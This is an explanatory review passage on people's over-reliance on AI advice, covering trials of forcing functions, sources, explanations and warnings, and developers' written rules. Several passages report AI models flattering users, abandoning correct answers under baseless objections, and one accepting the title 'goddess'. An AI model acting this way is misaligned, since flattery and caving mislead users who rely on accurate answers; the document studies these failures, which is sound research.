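AI is currently a doubtful substitute for an expert reviewer. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, and the correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models tended to rate everything fairly highly. However, human reviewers also often disagree with each other. In records from 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings matched the scientists' preferences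 in 62% to 69% of comparisons in biology and social science. Such training could make AI more useful for reviewing, but it might also teach a model scientists' fondness for familiar ideas.

A chatbot can also be wrong about whether a reference is real. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of 13 language models, found that they judged citations correctly 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

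Purpose-built tools do better when people check their results. Topaz and colleagues used AI to find thousands of invented references that authors, reviewers and editors had missed, although Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, said the team hadn't described its methods in enough detail. For *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025, then had the 100 most suspicious ones checked by hand. They confirmed invalid references in 65, found that the references in 22 were genuine, and couldn't settle the other 13. Without the manual checks, they would have wrongly accused researchers of citing invalid references in at least 22 publications.

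## Trials of ways to keep users thinking

The *Nature* journalists who screened papers for invented references caught their software's mistakes because they had planned to check its results by hand. People rarely plan such checks before asking an assistant a question, so several research teams have tried to build the checking into the assistant.

### Making people think before they see the advice

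Hospitals sometimes use checklists or required pauses to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with AI advice.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate on the plate, which participants could see for themselves. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. The forcing designs held them back in one of three ways:

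- Participants chose for themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. The three designs did not differ reliably. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

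It also hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with forcing and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The averages therefore imply that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the better the designs worked, the less people liked them, but the evidence is mixed. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance, though they found the forcing designs more complex. People who did better when the AI was wrong also liked and trusted it less. But noticing a system's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, so this correlation doesn't show that the delay annoyed them.

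People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than others did on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success rate from 2% to 11%, while the change for everyone else could have been due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove.

### Why both kinds of answer count

A design can make people reject more of an assistant's wrong answers just by making them suspicious of all its answers. Suppose the assistant answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user who rejects an answer gives the opposite one.

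| Version of the assistant (invented numbers) | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | User's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 14 | 78 |
| With a warning that makes users distrust everything | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| With links that help users spot errors | 72 | 10 | 82 |

Both changes reduce the number of wrong answers the user accepts from 14 to 10. A researcher who measured only that would rate them equally, even though the user loses 12 points with the warning and gains 4 with the links.

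The drawback of suspicion is easy to miss when the assistant is wrong half the time, as it is in many experiments. If 50 answers were right and 50 wrong, and the rates of acceptance stayed the same, the user would score 60 with or without the warning.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and some also list sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on both features. Each of 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time, gave its answer alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

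| What Theta showed | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without reducing acceptance of right ones.

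However, the study's conditions favoured sources. The links were genuine and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. A real assistant may cite a page that repeats its mistake, or one that doesn't exist. Participants had also agreed not to search the web, so they had no other way to check.

Even so, 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and about 20% for those given no links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such benefits may come more from the sources' credibility than from their content. Credibility can't be the whole explanation here, because a reputable link under a wrong answer should make people more likely to accept that answer.

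Explanations did help when they contained a visible flaw. For example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Better models will probably make fewer such errors. Sun (2026) also points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a consistent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

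The best design for accuracy depends on how reliable the assistant is. Theta was wrong half the time, and people did best with sources alone. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of the questions right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. But the explanations would also make them worse at catching errors.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

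*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other changes. Its 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with one change each: a reminder to verify it, highlighting on the words where the model's confidence was lowest, or the final answer removed so that readers had to work it out from the argument.

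The results for the reasoning questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Using colours to highlight words to which the model had given a low probability reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points. Acceptance of right advice also fell, by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance. One reason may be that the colours are hard to interpret, since a word can be improbable just because several others would have expressed the same fact.

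Only the reminder clearly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (P = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because the researchers made several comparisons and the reminder did not clearly improve that ratio on the bean jars.

Withholding the answer had a clearer drawback in the jar task, where people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some people apparently ignored the advice because it was too much work to use.

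The trial can't show how much answering first helps, because everyone answered before seeing the advice. But even after working out their own answers, people followed more than half of the ordinary wrong advice on the reasoning questions. On average, their confidence in their answers also rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they chose correctly.

A second trial tested the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. They switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

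The researchers made every case ambiguous, so the trial can't separate good advice from bad. The results are also consistent with a warning that halves the odds of switching or doubles them, so the trial is less conclusive than its title suggests. The students were already cautious, which left little room for a warning to make them more so. Still, TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that also suggests warning labels may be a weak safeguard, and labels about flattery had little effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

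### How the assistant itself could help

An assistant could also encourage thinking through what it writes. Before judging the student's essay on the voting age, it could ask her which of her arguments an opponent would attack first. This resembles the design in which people commit to an answer, but a model that tends to flatter could simply agree with the opinion she gives. Developers could reduce this risk by having the model write its assessment before it receives hers. The assistant could also give hints instead of answers, which prevented most of the harm in the Turkish school trial.

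Users can also question the assistant, but this may not help much. In a smaller study that preceded the Theta experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggestions for challenging its replies. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

If users object, a good assistant should keep a correct answer and give up a wrong one. Alnasser and colleagues tested whether models keep correct answers in their September 2026 comparison of 14 models. The models answered 210 questions, and a script then objected to each answer in several ways. Some objections called a claim false or baseless, while others questioned the model's competence or its right to give advice.

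About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that gave in on those was nearly always abandoning a correct answer. Across all the questions, the share of replies that dropped the original claim ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. More capable models weren't always firmer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than the average model. Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, though the harsher wording added no evidence.

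None of the objections offered a good argument, so the comparison can't show whether a model would change its answer for the right reason. A model that never changed its answer would look as good as one that judged each objection on its merits. As with users, researchers need to measure both whether a model rejects bad arguments and whether it accepts good ones. Each conversation also contained only one objection, while the delusional spirals developed over weeks.

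Declining the role of guru is harder to test. An assistant could refuse titles such as "Master", say it has no special knowledge of a user's destiny, and suggest she talk to people who know her. The models in Alnasser and colleagues' comparison often referred users to a doctor or lawyer, but on politics and religion they deferred to others in only 14% to 15% of replies. This may be because those subjects have no single recognised expert. Users who treat an assistant as a guru tend to ask about subjects like these.

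A chatbot can become a guru to users even if it contradicts them. In the three-week trial of flattery, people asked the challenging chatbot for verdicts about as often as they asked the flattering one.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in a document it calls a constitution, which it also uses in training. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude not to flatter people, or to encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone needs working code but doesn't want to learn programming. It also compares trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopaedia. Such trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable and the trust depends on that reliability, which is close to what researchers mean by calibrated trust.

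In its equivalent, the Model Spec (December 2025 version), OpenAI asks its models to help users without flattering them, to criticise their work honestly, and not to change position just to agree with them. It also wants the models to support users' relationships with other people and not encourage emotional dependence. Neither company asks its models to withhold answers by default so that users practise.

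Written rules don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI had already published its rule against flattery when it released the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. In the audit with a simulated user that October, GPT-5 flattered the user more often than it disagreed. The records in which Claude accepted the title "goddess" date from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the current style of constitution, so they can't show whether later models follow it.

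Alnasser and colleagues' comparison is newer but only partly relevant. GPT-5.2's firmness is consistent with OpenAI's rule about not changing position to please, and Haiku 4.5's tendency to yield doesn't fit Anthropic's aims well. However, the researchers ran the models outside the companies' own chat interfaces and didn't grade the replies against either company's document. Researchers could test the rules on flattery directly by giving a model strong and weak essays, each from a user who says she is proud of it, and measuring whether the praise depends on the quality of the essay or on the user's pride.

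### Alternatives to chat

Some critics think the problem comes from conversation itself, so making chatbots behave better can't solve it. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) that earlier tools let users inspect the intermediate steps. A search engine lists pages that the reader has to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions as formulas. A chatbot merges these steps into one confident reply, and the habits of polite conversation discourage people from disputing it. They also cite a study in which models from several developers, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers, so asking a second chatbot may not add much variety.

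They favour specialised tools over one general chatbot. For the student's essay, such a tool might mark the weakest step in her argument and show what two opposing writers have said about it, without giving an overall verdict. Gutoreva and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

The trials support some of these ideas more than others. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, whereas explanations made them accept more answers, right or wrong, and highlighting uncertainty didn't clearly improve their choices. Programmers also learned more with web search than with an assistant, which offers some support for tools that leave people work to do. But Ghosh and colleagues present an argument, not a trial, and they acknowledge that chatbots have benefits. Someone who can't use a specialised tool, or doesn't know which one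 she needs, can still ask a chatbot in her own words.

### Who should decide

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid friction. In Bo and colleagues' trial, each of the three changes made the advice seem less helpful to people. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping medical disclaimers may be one way for companies to win trust as they compete for users. Training on users' approval creates a similar pressure because it can reward flattery.

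Friction can also be wrong even if a company is willing to lose customers over it. A parent who asks about a child's medicine, for example, needs to be told the dose rather than made to calculate it. An adult who asks a question and gets a hint may reasonably feel treated like a child. She may already know the subject, have a deadline, or have decided she doesn't need the skill. The assistant usually can't tell, and if it guesses wrong, it wastes her time for a benefit she never wanted.

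This is a strong case for leaving the choice to users, but it matters when they choose. The chess students, who could choose again at every move, knew they were overusing the button. Many of the people who donated their chat histories also said they used AI more than they wanted to. Giving such people an answer whenever they ask doesn't fully respect their wishes.

An assistant could let users choose in advance to limit its help. Before starting an essay, a student could switch on a setting that restricts the assistant to questions and hints until she has finished a draft. This would mostly avoid the objection to paternalism because she would be restricting herself, and a parent asking about a sick child wouldn't see the setting unless he looked for it. But people who don't think they rely too much on AI wouldn't turn it on. Schools can require such a setting for their pupils, as they already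 ban calculators in some exams, but nobody has that authority over most adults.
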